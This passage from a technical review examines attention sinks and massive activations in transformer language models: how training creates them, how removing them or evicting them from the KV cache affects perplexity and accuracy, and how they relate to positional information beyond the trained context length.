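where $C$ is a positive number, learned for each head. Long vectors hardly change, but short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink further, and so do most of the gradients that reach them. The attention weights don't depend on value vectors in the same layer, so V-scale leaves that part of the calculation alone. At both model sizes, the sinks survived, the first token's hidden states became much smaller, and the validation loss was slightly lower than in the standard models.

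The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of gradients. V-scale also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which makes it easier for an attention head to output almost nothing. If huge activations normally help keep that vector short, V-scale could make them unnecessary through this forward effect rather than through gradients. The theory is also incomplete, because training reduces the loss and does not directly reward small gradients. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why huge activations are useful once a gradient sink exists, but do not fully explain how the model learns them.

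### What limits the growth

The inequality does not explain why the values would stop growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, looked for an explanation in the balance between the optimizer and weight decay. They trained models of 51 to 380 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens and also analyzed training checkpoints of the Pythia models.

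The experiments show that weight decay opposes activation growth, although the paper's full title refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". When training of the 51-million-parameter model continued from a point near the peak without weight decay, the median size of its activations kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different strengths of decay $\lambda$, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times the decay roughly halved the peak. With no decay, no peak appeared during the run.

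Their explanation concerns the weights $w$ that write the massive activation into the residual stream. At each step, the optimizer AdamW changes them by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\tilde g+\lambda w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it using past gradients. The weights grow as long as

$$-\frac{\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\lambda .$$

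If the optimizer's outward push is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the activation, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is proportional to $m$, the left side falls as $1/m^2$. It equals $\lambda$ when $m$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. McClendon and colleagues fitted the $1/m$ rule to the observed peaks, so the agreement is not an independent prediction. The rule also doesn't explain the decline after the peak. At their standard setting, the weights kept growing while the activation shrank, and they did not determine why.

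In a 7B model trained by Sun and colleagues, removing a weight decay of 0.1 raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 33.8%. Gu and colleagues also found fewer sinks without weight decay. Larger activations therefore don't bring more sinks. Once a few values dominate a token's normalized vector, making those values larger before normalization hardly changes the vector.

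The choice of dimensions seems to be accidental. Three Pythia-410m models that differ only in their random seed share no top-three sink dimension. In the standard run, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000. Dimension 1415 of LLaMA2-7B probably has no special role in the architecture either, and retraining the model with another seed would probably put its massive activations in other dimensions.

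These results also show that "by-product of architecture" is too narrow a description, because the optimizer contributes too. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients are far too weak to sustain the large values against weight decay, and only AdamW's rescaling makes them strong enough. Guo and colleagues saw massive activations in their toy task with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Park and colleagues (2025), cited by McClendon and colleagues, replaced Adam with another optimizer and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

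### Weakening and deleting sinks in a finished model

A model trained with sinks has had no chance to adapt to their absence. Shi and colleagues compared partial and complete interventions in Qwen3-4B. They zeroed part of the first token's input, starting with the dimensions that have the largest RMSNorm gains, in every attention block from the layer where massive activations emerge onward. They did this either at test time, in a model already fine-tuned on instructions, or throughout fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on five question sets.

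| Share of dimensions set to zero | Only at test time | During fine-tuning and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.43% | n/a |
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% |

Zeroing up to 70% of the dimensions weakened the sink and slightly raised accuracy. The gains are at most half a percentage point, so it is safer to conclude only that the model tolerates a weaker sink. The choice of dimensions mattered, because zeroing random dimensions or those with the largest activations substantially lowered performance.

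Zeroing the whole input was far more damaging. This also zeroes the first token's key and value, making it Miller's invisible token, and later layers lose access to the first token's information. Accuracy fell by more than 26 percentage points when the model had not been trained with this change, but by only about two when fine-tuning included it. Most of the damage on these tests therefore came from removing something the other weights relied on.

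Fine-tuning did not fully restore performance. With the whole input set to zero during mathematics training, accuracy on GSM8K was 14.59%, compared with 20.26% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. After safety training, the score on SORRY-Bench, which tests responses to harmful requests (lower is better), was 10.45 instead of 3.18.

Shi and colleagues write that complete removal consistently degrades performance, but some of their scores improved. Without any adaptation, GSM8K accuracy was 20.89%, slightly above the ordinary model's, and the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, rose from 66.22% to 79.78%. The GSM8K result is weak evidence in either direction, since the researchers limited answers to 128 tokens, which may have cut off many solutions.

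### Gates in current models

Gates have moved from experiments into large open-weight models. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, and Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that a newer model, Kimi K3, uses gated softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use *linear attention*, which replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size summary. The linear layers have no softmax weights that must sum to one, so the usual reason for a sink doesn't apply to them. Kimi K3 accepts up to one million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues note that its technical report gives benchmark scores and no sink measurements.

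Their own experiments cannot fill that gap because they are a small pilot, with models of about one million parameters trained on 96-token texts and tested on at most 768 tokens. The models had to find a planted item in mostly meaningless text. At the training length, the first token received 26.1% of attention with the gate and 31.6% without it, but three runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. Their gates also stayed mostly open, which leaves heads with the same need for a sink. The gates averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues.

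Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. When only the final answer counted toward the loss, the ungated model gave the first token 4.9% of its attention, with almost no variation between runs, and found the item about as often as before. This fits the no-op account, because most positions no longer needed a useful output. However, both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and picking a candidate answer from the text at random would have scored 25%.

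The pilot also included two hybrids of linear and gated attention modeled on Kimi K3, with a simplified linear layer. In their softmax layers, the first token received 18.3% and 20.2% of the attention. Neither hybrid learned the task. They answered correctly 6.0% and 5.7% of the time, while guessing would score 8.3%, so these attention figures are not evidence of how sinks behave in a working hybrid.

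## What breaks when sink tokens are evicted from the cache

A chatbot in a long conversation cannot store every key and value it has computed. *Window attention* saves memory by caching only those of the most recent tokens. If the cache holds 1,024 tokens, the 1,025th replaces the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) that window attention fails as soon as the first token leaves the cache. Their remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens alongside those of the recent ones, and needs no retraining.

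They first ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with three versions of the cache.

| Cache contents | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 recent tokens | 5,158.07 |
| 4 initial tokens and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the initial tokens, and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.60 |

The same failure appears in question answering. The researchers joined the multiple-choice science questions of ARC into one continuous stream and gave it to chat versions of Llama 2. On the easier questions, the 70B model scored 91.29% when it saw each question separately, 0.12% with window attention and 91.37% with StreamingLLM.

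Evicting the sink tokens degrades other models less. The next table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the rest.

| Model | No initial tokens | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
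| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Falcon and Pythia get worse without their initial tokens but still predict text, while Llama-2-7B fails. Keeping four tokens became standard, although only Llama-2-7B, of the four models tested, needed that many. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't consistently begin with the same token. Llama 2's developers added an opening marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. This explanation doesn't account for the other three models, which need only one token, unless their training texts began with the same token more often.

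Llama-2-7B has a second sink at the first period or newline, and a cache that keeps only the first token will eventually evict it. More generally, *KeyDiff* (2025) notes that sink positions vary across heads and layers and can come after the first few tokens.

### The effect on one head

Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 8 and each of 1,000 recent tokens a score of 0. The sink's share of the attention is

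$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+1000\,e^0}=\frac{2981}{3981}\approx 0.75 ,$$

and the recent tokens share the other 0.25. Once the sink is gone, the softmax divides all of the attention among the recent tokens. Their relative weights stay the same, but their total weight rises from 0.25 to 1, so the head writes about four times as much of their content into the residual stream.

For any head, let $p$ be the sink's attention weight, $v_s$ its value vector, and $u$ the weighted average of the remaining tokens' value vectors. Eviction changes the output from $p\,v_s+(1-p)\,u$ to $u$, so the error is

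$$\Delta = u-\left(p\,v_s+(1-p)\,u\right)=p\,(u-v_s).$$

*DropKV* (2026) derives the same result in the form $\frac{p}{1-p}(a-v_s)$, where $a$ is the original output. The content from the remaining tokens grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.05 for a head that gives the sink 5% of its attention and 100 for a head that gives it 99%. Eviction therefore disturbs dormant heads the most, because they had been adding almost nothing and now contribute at full strength. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, token 4,096 often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers.

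Evicting an ordinary token is much less harmful. In the example, each recent token has a weight of about 0.00025, so removing one barely changes the other weights. As *ResKV* (2026) points out, eviction deletes terms from both the numerator and the denominator of the attention formula. Evicting a sink with a short value vector removes almost nothing from the numerator but, in this example, removes three quarters of the denominator.

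### How the error spreads through later layers

The errors from all the heads in a layer add up in the residual stream:

$$\delta=\sum_{n=1}^{H}W_O^{(n)}\,p_n\left(u_n-v_{s,n}\right).$$

*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) uses this kind of sum to estimate the harm from an eviction. The estimate is exact for one layer if that layer's queries, keys and values are unchanged, but the eviction changes them in later layers.

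RMSNorm cannot undo the damage, because it corrects a hidden state's size but not its direction. If the error is at right angles to the original hidden state and $r$ times as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

An error a quarter as long as the hidden state leaves a similarity of 0.97, but such errors can accumulate across layers. Suppose 30 layers each add an error of that size to a hidden state whose own length stays fixed. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their total length is about 1.4 times that of the hidden state and the similarity falls to 0.59, or to 0.13 if they all point the same way. Ordinary tokens also lack the massive activations that would make such errors small by comparison.

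The altered hidden states produce altered keys and values, which enter the cache and affect later tokens. Once the window has moved by its full length, every entry in the cache has been computed without the sink.

The account of accumulating errors is plausible but largely untested, because direct measurements are scarce. Xiao and colleagues report perplexity, accuracy and attention patterns, but not hidden states after eviction. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* compares its residual-stream estimate with the actual change in the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) maps how the disturbance is distributed across layers and heads, but both study evictions in general, not the loss of a sink. The closest evidence comes from Barbero and colleagues, who compared hidden states in Gemma 7B with and without its opening marker. However,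 they removed the marker from the input rather than from the cache, so another token became the first.

### Denominator, constant or position

The sink could be important for three reasons. It adds a large term to the softmax denominator, which keeps the other tokens' weights small. It may contribute a useful constant through $v_s$. Its key could also serve as a positional reference that marks the start of the text.

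The formula $p(u-v_s)$ includes the first two effects, and either could be larger. Suppose the 1,000 recent value vectors in the example have length 1 and unrelated directions, while $v_s$ has length 0.1. The average $u$ then has length about 0.03, so eviction adds unwanted content of length 0.02 and removes a constant of length 0.07. If the recent value vectors instead point in somewhat similar directions and $u$ has length 0.5, the unwanted content has length 0.37, much larger than the constant.

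The newline experiment shows that the meaning of the initial tokens hardly matters, but it does not show which of the three explanations is right. In Llama models, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states, so all four newlines should become sinks. They would then supply nearly the same keys and values as the original first token, from the same positions.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also used a slower method that discards the cache for every new token and runs the model again on the recent tokens alone. Perplexity is about as low as with StreamingLLM, even though the start of the text is gone. The oldest token in the window can now attend only to itself, so it becomes a new sink. Evidently, almost any token can serve as a sink if the model processes it as the first token. Giving a token the first position number is probably not enough. If the researchers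 numbered positions in the window-only cache as they did in StreamingLLM, the oldest token in that cache was also at position zero, yet Llama-2-13B still collapsed.

They also trained three models with 160 million parameters, following the Pythia-160M recipe. The first was a standard model. The second used Miller's softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator; they call this a *zero sink*. The third had a learnable sink token at the start of every training text. Each cache held 1,024 tokens in total.

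| Model | No initial tokens | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learnable sink | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learnable token works without any other initial tokens, but it makes the model more fragile. Removing it raises perplexity to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model without its initial tokens. The learnable token has a key, a value and a position, so this result does not show which of them matters.

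The zero sink is a better test because it has no value vector and no position, but the meaning of its result depends on what Xiao and colleagues removed in the first column. Learnable sink tokens count toward the number of tokens kept, since a model trained with two of them had a perplexity of 25.73 with one kept and 18.05 with both. Xiao and colleagues describe the zero sink as a prepended token too, so "no initial tokens" probably means that they removed the extra 1 from the denominator. If so, losing this 1 accounts for nearly all of the increase in perplexity from 19.90 to 29,214. That is plausible because, to do nothing, a head in this model must make the exponentials of its real scores very small. If these exponentials add up to 0.01, removing the 1 multiplies the head's output by about 100.

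If the 1 stayed in place, the same row would support the opposite conclusion, that a fixed term in the denominator can't replace the initial tokens. Even on the first reading, the fixed term was not a complete substitute, because the zero sink alone gave 19.90, while adding three real tokens gave 18.01.

Newer models make the term adjustable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI introduced in its gpt-oss models:

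$$A_{i,j}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}}} ,$$

where $b$ is a number that each head learns. This sink has no value vector and no position. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses it in a model that alternates window attention with full attention, and reports that such models match or outperform ones with full attention in every layer. Most tokens in the window layers can't see the first token at all, so a term in the denominator seems to be enough there.

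The term $b$ does not replace the first token as a sink everywhere. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that after the same kind of term was added, several heads still used the first token as a sink, and perplexity did not consistently improve. One possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every query. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a retrospective on StreamingLLM, points out that a sink token's key, unlike a single number, can match some queries better than others.

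These results favor the denominator explanation over the other two, at least in models trained with such a term. Llama 2 may also depend on the constant, because its later layers learned to work with $v_s$ present.

### Renumbering positions

StreamingLLM also assigns positions based on a token's place in the cache rather than in the original text. If the cache contains tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. In models with rotary position encoding, StreamingLLM stores each key before rotation, then rotates it according to its current place in the cache. MPT lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, so StreamingLLM calculates the reduction from the new positions.

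Without this step, the distance to the sink would eventually exceed any seen in training, which is one of the problems with full attention beyond the trained length. With the step and a cache of 1,024 tokens, no distance exceeds 1,023, even after four million tokens. The step shortens only the distance between the recent tokens and the sink. The recent tokens are consecutive, so their distances from one another do not change.

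Renumbering is riskier when the retained tokens are scattered across the text. H2O, a 2023 eviction method, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, tested H2O on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a *reasoning model* that writes out many intermediate steps before answering. They used 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and always kept four sink tokens.

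| Cache size | Accuracy with renumbered positions | Accuracy with original positions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 5% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 49% | 78% |
| 4,096 | 67% | 75% |

With renumbering and 512 tokens, every answer ran to the length limit, and with 1,024 tokens, 93 of the 100 answers were empty. The two columns come from different hardware and software, but switching platforms changed accuracy by at most six percentage points in the other comparisons. Keeping the sinks therefore does not guarantee stable output if the retained tokens have misleading positions.

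### Fluent output without the evicted content

A restored sink keeps the attention weights near their usual values, but it cannot supply information from evicted tokens, because its key and value are nearly the same in every text. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a Llama-2-7B variant trained for longer contexts. They gave it a stream of facts and asked about one that had appeared a fixed distance earlier. Each column shows accuracy for one total cache size.

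| Distance to the answer | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0.00% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 9,200 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.70% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer is outside the cache. A larger cache holds more answers, but the model often uses an answer at a given distance less well than it would with a smaller cache.

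Perplexity barely reflects this loss. On books, reducing Llama-2-7B's cache from 2,048 to 512 tokens raised perplexity only from 9.08 to 9.73, since the nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. StreamingLLM's stable perplexity over four million tokens is therefore evidence that it still predicts text fluently, but not that it can recall earlier text.

Initial tokens can also contain information the task needs. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 with four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones, but 18.2 with 1,750 of each. Cutting the middle out of the input gave 18.7.

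Most later methods therefore keep the sink tokens and try to choose the rest of the cache more carefully. *BellowsKV* (2026) notes that nearly all of them exempt the initial tokens and a recent window from eviction. They can still permanently discard a token that seems useless now but matters to a later query.

### Eviction in models with weak sinks

Many newer models have weaker sinks, for example because they use gates or a learned term in the softmax denominator. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) found a sink in 86% to 90% of heads in Llama 3 models but in almost none in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. They tested eviction with 8,192-token texts from RULER, a set of tasks that require information from a long text. The table shows how much of its full-cache accuracy each model kept with a 2,048-token cache.

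| Model | Sink strength or mechanism | Sink and recent window | ValueDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | strong sink | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | strong sink | 40.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | gated attention | 42.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | gated attention | 42.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | learned denominator term | 39.3% | 91.3% |

ValueDiff scores a token by how far its value vector $v_j$ is from the average $\bar v$ of the $n$ vectors in the cache, and evicts the tokens with the lowest scores. The rule follows from the same arithmetic as the sink example. If future attention were uniform, removing token $j$ would change a head's output by

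$$\frac{\lVert v_j-\bar v\rVert}{n-1} .$$

This assumption would fit a sink poorly, because a sink can have a short value vector and still take most of the attention. But it suits models that spread their attention more evenly. In the two Llama 3 models, KeyDiff, which keeps tokens whose keys point in unusual directions, scored 89.6% for the 8B model and 92.9% for the 3B model, slightly better than ValueDiff. ManifoldKV, which keeps tokens whose keys lie far from the average key, scored only 60.9% and 40.5%.

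In Park and colleagues' results, a cache of sink and recent tokens kept about 40% of accuracy in both the strong-sink Llama models and the weak-sink models in the table, which points to missing content as the common problem. They suggest that this cache has an extra disadvantage in weak-sink models because the first token no longer anchors attention, but their results don't show one.

All the methods in this comparison kept the first token, so the comparison does not show what happens when a weak-sink model loses that token. The denominator explanation predicts little harm, because cache eviction can't remove GPT-OSS-20B's learned term, which is a model parameter, or Qwen3.5's gates, which are computed from the current hidden state. A large increase in perplexity after eviction would suggest that the first token still has another function in these models.

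### Eviction in reasoning models

Cache eviction is especially hard for reasoning models because their chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and refer back to earlier results. In *Not All Thoughts Need HBM*, Yuan, Shen and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 school math problems from GSM8K. Evicting half the cache reduced accuracy from 71% to 2.5%, even though the eviction method kept sink tokens. When they instead moved most of the less-used entries to ordinary computer memory and fetched them before each attention step, accuracy was 65%.

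They attribute the collapse to lost intermediate results. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and some of the figures are inconsistent. For the same method, model and nominal 10% eviction rate on 50 problems, one table gives 62% accuracy and another 34%. Their theoretical limit on the error is also incomplete:

$$\text{error}\le 2\sum_{j\in E}A_j\,\lVert v_j\rVert ,$$

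where $E$ is the set of evicted tokens and $A_j$ is the attention each had received. If the only evicted token is a sink with a zero value vector, this limit is zero. But the remaining tokens' weights still rise, so the true error can be large. The formula covers what eviction removes but not what the softmax then amplifies.

Kolawole and Smith found much milder damage when the retained tokens kept their original positions. On 495 MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 69.9% with a full cache and 66.7% with H2O and a 1,024-token cache. Yuan and colleagues got only 30% from H2O at that cache size, on easier problems but with a different model and a shorter limit on answer length. If their software renumbered the retained tokens, that could explain part of the gap.

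The types of error also differ. Kolawole and Smith, again with 1,024 tokens in the cache, separated answers that never finished from answers that were wrong.

| Eviction method | Total errors | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 89 | 60 |
| RaaS | 149 | 87 | 62 |
| H2O | 165 | 97 | 68 |
| EpiKV without its query term | 182 | 122 | 60 |
| EpiKV | 147 | 91 | 56 |
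| ThinKV | 301 | 158 | 143 |

Most unfinished answers were loops. In one, the model found the correct answer, 2220, repeated it hundreds of times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. Adding EpiKV's query term, which keeps the tokens that best match the model's latest queries, removed 31 of the unfinished answers. Filling spare room in the cache according to a score fixed when each token was generated usually caused more loops. Both versions of EpiKV always kept the whole prompt, including the first token, so the loss of the sink cannot explain the difference between them.

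It is unknown whether losing the sink contributed to ThinKV's failure, because there is no record of whether ThinKV or LongFlow evicted the first token. Both methods protect only recent tokens, so either could have evicted it. ThinKV was the only method that added many wrong answers as well as loops, and it scored 39.2% at this cache size, while LongFlow scored 62.4%.

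## Whether sink tokens keep hidden states stable past the trained length

StreamingLLM kept perplexity low over four million tokens by keeping a few sink tokens in the cache and limiting both how many tokens the model attends to and how far apart their positions are. All three match what the model saw in training, so the result doesn't show that sinks alone stabilize a model far past its trained length.

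Full attention never discards the first token, so it offers a simple test of whether sink tokens keep hidden states stable past the trained length. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured perplexity on scientific papers as texts grew past that length. The last column gives results for the paper's own method, also called LM-Infinite, which resembles StreamingLLM.

| Model | Trained length | Full attention, 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | LM-Infinite, 8K |
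|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2K | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 3.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2K | 3.9 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4K | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 | 3.3 |

Keeping the first token in the cache is therefore not enough. Window attention fails for the opposite reason. It keeps token counts and distances within the trained range but drops the sink, which Llama 2 and some other models need for this kind of cache to work.

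### Distances, token counts and the first tokens

Han and colleagues identify three things that change when a text exceeds the trained length. The first is distance, since tokens must attend to others that are further away than any in training. They prove that if a model keeps telling more and more distances apart, its attention scores must grow without limit:

$$\sup_{q,k,\,d\le n}\left|w(q,k,d)\right|\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\alpha(n)}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{2r}}\frac{\epsilon}{4e}.$$

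Here $w(q,k,d)$ is the score for a query and key at distance $d$, $\alpha(n)$ is the number of groups of distances up to $n$ that the model can tell apart, $\epsilon$ is how much the groups' scores must differ, and $r$ measures how flexible the scoring function is. This bound rises too slowly to explain a sudden failure. For rotary encoding, the paper's upper limit for $r$ is twice the dimension of a query vector, or 256 in LLaMA2-7B, and at that limit doubling $\alpha$ raises the bound by about 0.1%. The paper's measurements are better evidence, because they show that the largest attention scores in Llama-2 rose substantially once texts exceeded 4,000 tokens.

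The second change is that more tokens share the attention. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the entropy of the attention weights over $n$ tokens, which measures how evenly they are spread, is at least $\ln n-2B$, so it keeps growing with $n$. Adding tokens also weakens a sink. If the scores stay the same, a sink that gets 75% of a head's attention among 1,000 other tokens would get only about 9% among 32,000.

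The third is the loss of the initial tokens when a window moves past them. Han and colleagues projected Llama-2's second-layer hidden states onto two dimensions and found that some of the first 25 or so tokens formed two tight clusters far from the rest. They concluded that initial tokens encode absolute position. Massive activations could explain the clusters equally well, because two tokens acquire such activations in that layer.

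LM-Infinite addresses all three changes. Each token attends to the first few tokens and to a recent window, and the model treats any distance above the trained length as equal to that length. Han and colleagues tested each part separately in LLaMA-7B on texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Version | First tokens visible | Distances in range | Token count in range | Loss past 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
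| Full attention | yes | no | no | explodes |
| Recent window only | no | yes | yes | second worst of the five |
| First tokens and window, true distances | yes | no | yes | explodes |
| All tokens, capped distances | yes | yes | no | keeps rising |
| LM-Infinite | yes | yes | yes | stable |

The third row is the most informative about sinks. The model can see the first tokens and a normal number of others, and only the distance to the first tokens is unfamiliar. It still fails almost immediately. A visible sink token apparently helps LLaMA little at a distance it never saw in training.

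Keeping one initial token is enough to keep the loss low on long texts, provided the model treats it as being at a distance seen in training. On texts of 16,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's loss was 6.43 with no initial tokens and 1.03 with one, or perplexities of about 620 and 2.8. Keeping 100 made almost no further difference, but keeping 2,000 raised the loss to 4.96. LM-Infinite assigns the same distance to all initial tokens that are far away, so a large block of them loses its word order. A large block also increases the number of tokens sharing the attention.

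These experiments measured prediction loss. Hidden states could drift considerably before the loss rises, and the loss could rise for reasons other than drift.

### Separating position from content

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, measured hidden states more directly. They split the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ of text $s$ into two parts:

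$$h^{s}_{l,t}=p_{l,t}+c^{s}_{l,t},\qquad p_{l,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}h^{s}_{l,t}=u_l+m_{l,t}.$$

The *positional vector* $p_{l,t}$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over $N$ texts, about 32,000 in this study. The *semantic vector* $c^{s}_{l,t}$ is the rest of the hidden state, which depends on the particular text. The positional vector is the sum of $u_l$, the average over all positions within the trained length, and the *positional basis* $m_{l,t}$, the difference between position $t$ and that average.

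The researchers trained six versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 50 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens. Three used full attention, one with rotary encoding, one with ALiBi (a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance, as in MPT) and one with no position encoding. The other three used window attention throughout this training. One had rotary encoding and a window of 512 tokens, and the other two had no position encoding and windows of 512 and 80 tokens.

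Even without position encoding, a model can work out where a token is, because the causal mask treats the first token differently. In the first layer, the first token's attention output is its own value vector, so its average over many texts is the mean value vector $\bar v$. If later tokens attended evenly to everything before them, their average would be the same:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{1}{i}\,v^{s}_{j}=\bar v .$$

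Real attention heads give some tokens more weight than others, which moves the averages of later tokens away from $\bar v$. The shift grows quickly over the first few positions and then levels off. After one layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by layer 7 the vectors differed across the whole text.

To find out where later tokens get this information, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the initial tokens' value vectors and recomputed the positional vectors of tokens after position 256, then repeated the test on three widely used models. Each cell below shows the cosine similarity between the old and new positional vectors, followed by perplexity. In the last column, "later tokens" are tokens 4 to 256 in the two small models and 32 to 256 in the others.

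| Model | Original perplexity | Values of first four tokens removed | Only their positional basis removed | Only their semantic vector removed | Values of later tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no encoding | 7.56 | −0.16; over 1,000 | −0.18; over 1,000 | 1.00; 8.20 | 0.98; 8.97 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | 0.84; 11.98 | 0.17; over 1,000 | 1.00; 6.63 | 0.99; 6.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 0.75; 16.27 | 0.21; over 1,000 | 0.93; 17.6 | 1.00; 6.63 |
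| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 0.98; 8.03 | 0.54; over 1,000 | 0.91; 42.27 | 1.00; 6.56 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 0.98; 9.51 | 0.74; 217.13 | 1.00; 8.09 | 1.00; 8.03 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the initial tokens act as *anchors* from which later tokens derive their positions. The evidence is strong for the model without position encoding, where removing four value vectors left later positional vectors with no resemblance to the originals. It is weaker for the rotary models, which have another source of positional information. In Yi and Qwen, the later positional vectors hardly changed. (All positional vectors in a layer share the component $u_l$, so a similarity of 0.84 could still hide a large change in the part that distinguishes one position from another.)

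Removing the positional basis did much more damage than removing the whole value vector, even though the basis is only part of that vector. This is probably because sink values are short. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, then $u+m\approx 0$ and its positional basis $m$ is roughly $-u$. Removing the basis leaves $u$, a vector of ordinary size, which every head that attends strongly to the sink then adds to its output. The perplexities above 1,000 in the rotary models may therefore come from turning a near-zero contribution into a large one, and not from losing an anchor.

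The results for whole value vectors also help explain what Llama models lose when the sink leaves the cache. Removing the values keeps the sink's keys in the softmax denominator but takes away whatever constant the sink adds. In Llama-3-8B this raised perplexity from 6.74 to 16.27, so the constant seems to matter in a large model, but the damage is far smaller than the collapse of Llama 2 after eviction. The edit doesn't fully isolate the constant's effect, because it also removed the content of three other tokens and changed the first token's own hidden state in later layers.

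### How the sink fades

Dong and colleagues then ran three models with full attention on texts twice their trained length. The small model here is a second version without position encoding, trained from scratch. The similarity is between positional vectors beyond the trained length and those within it.

| | Llama-3-8B | Yi-9B | Small model, no encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained length | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
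| Attention to initial tokens within the trained length | 46.7% | 68% | 17% |
| Same, from 1 to 1.5 times the trained length | 10% | 34.4% | 2% |
| Same, from 1.5 to 2 times | 0.5% | 5.6% | 0.06% |
| Perplexity at the trained length | 6.74 | 7.08 | 11.75 |
| Perplexity at twice the trained length | over 1,000 | 102.58 | 351.49 |
| Similarity of positional vectors at twice the trained length | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

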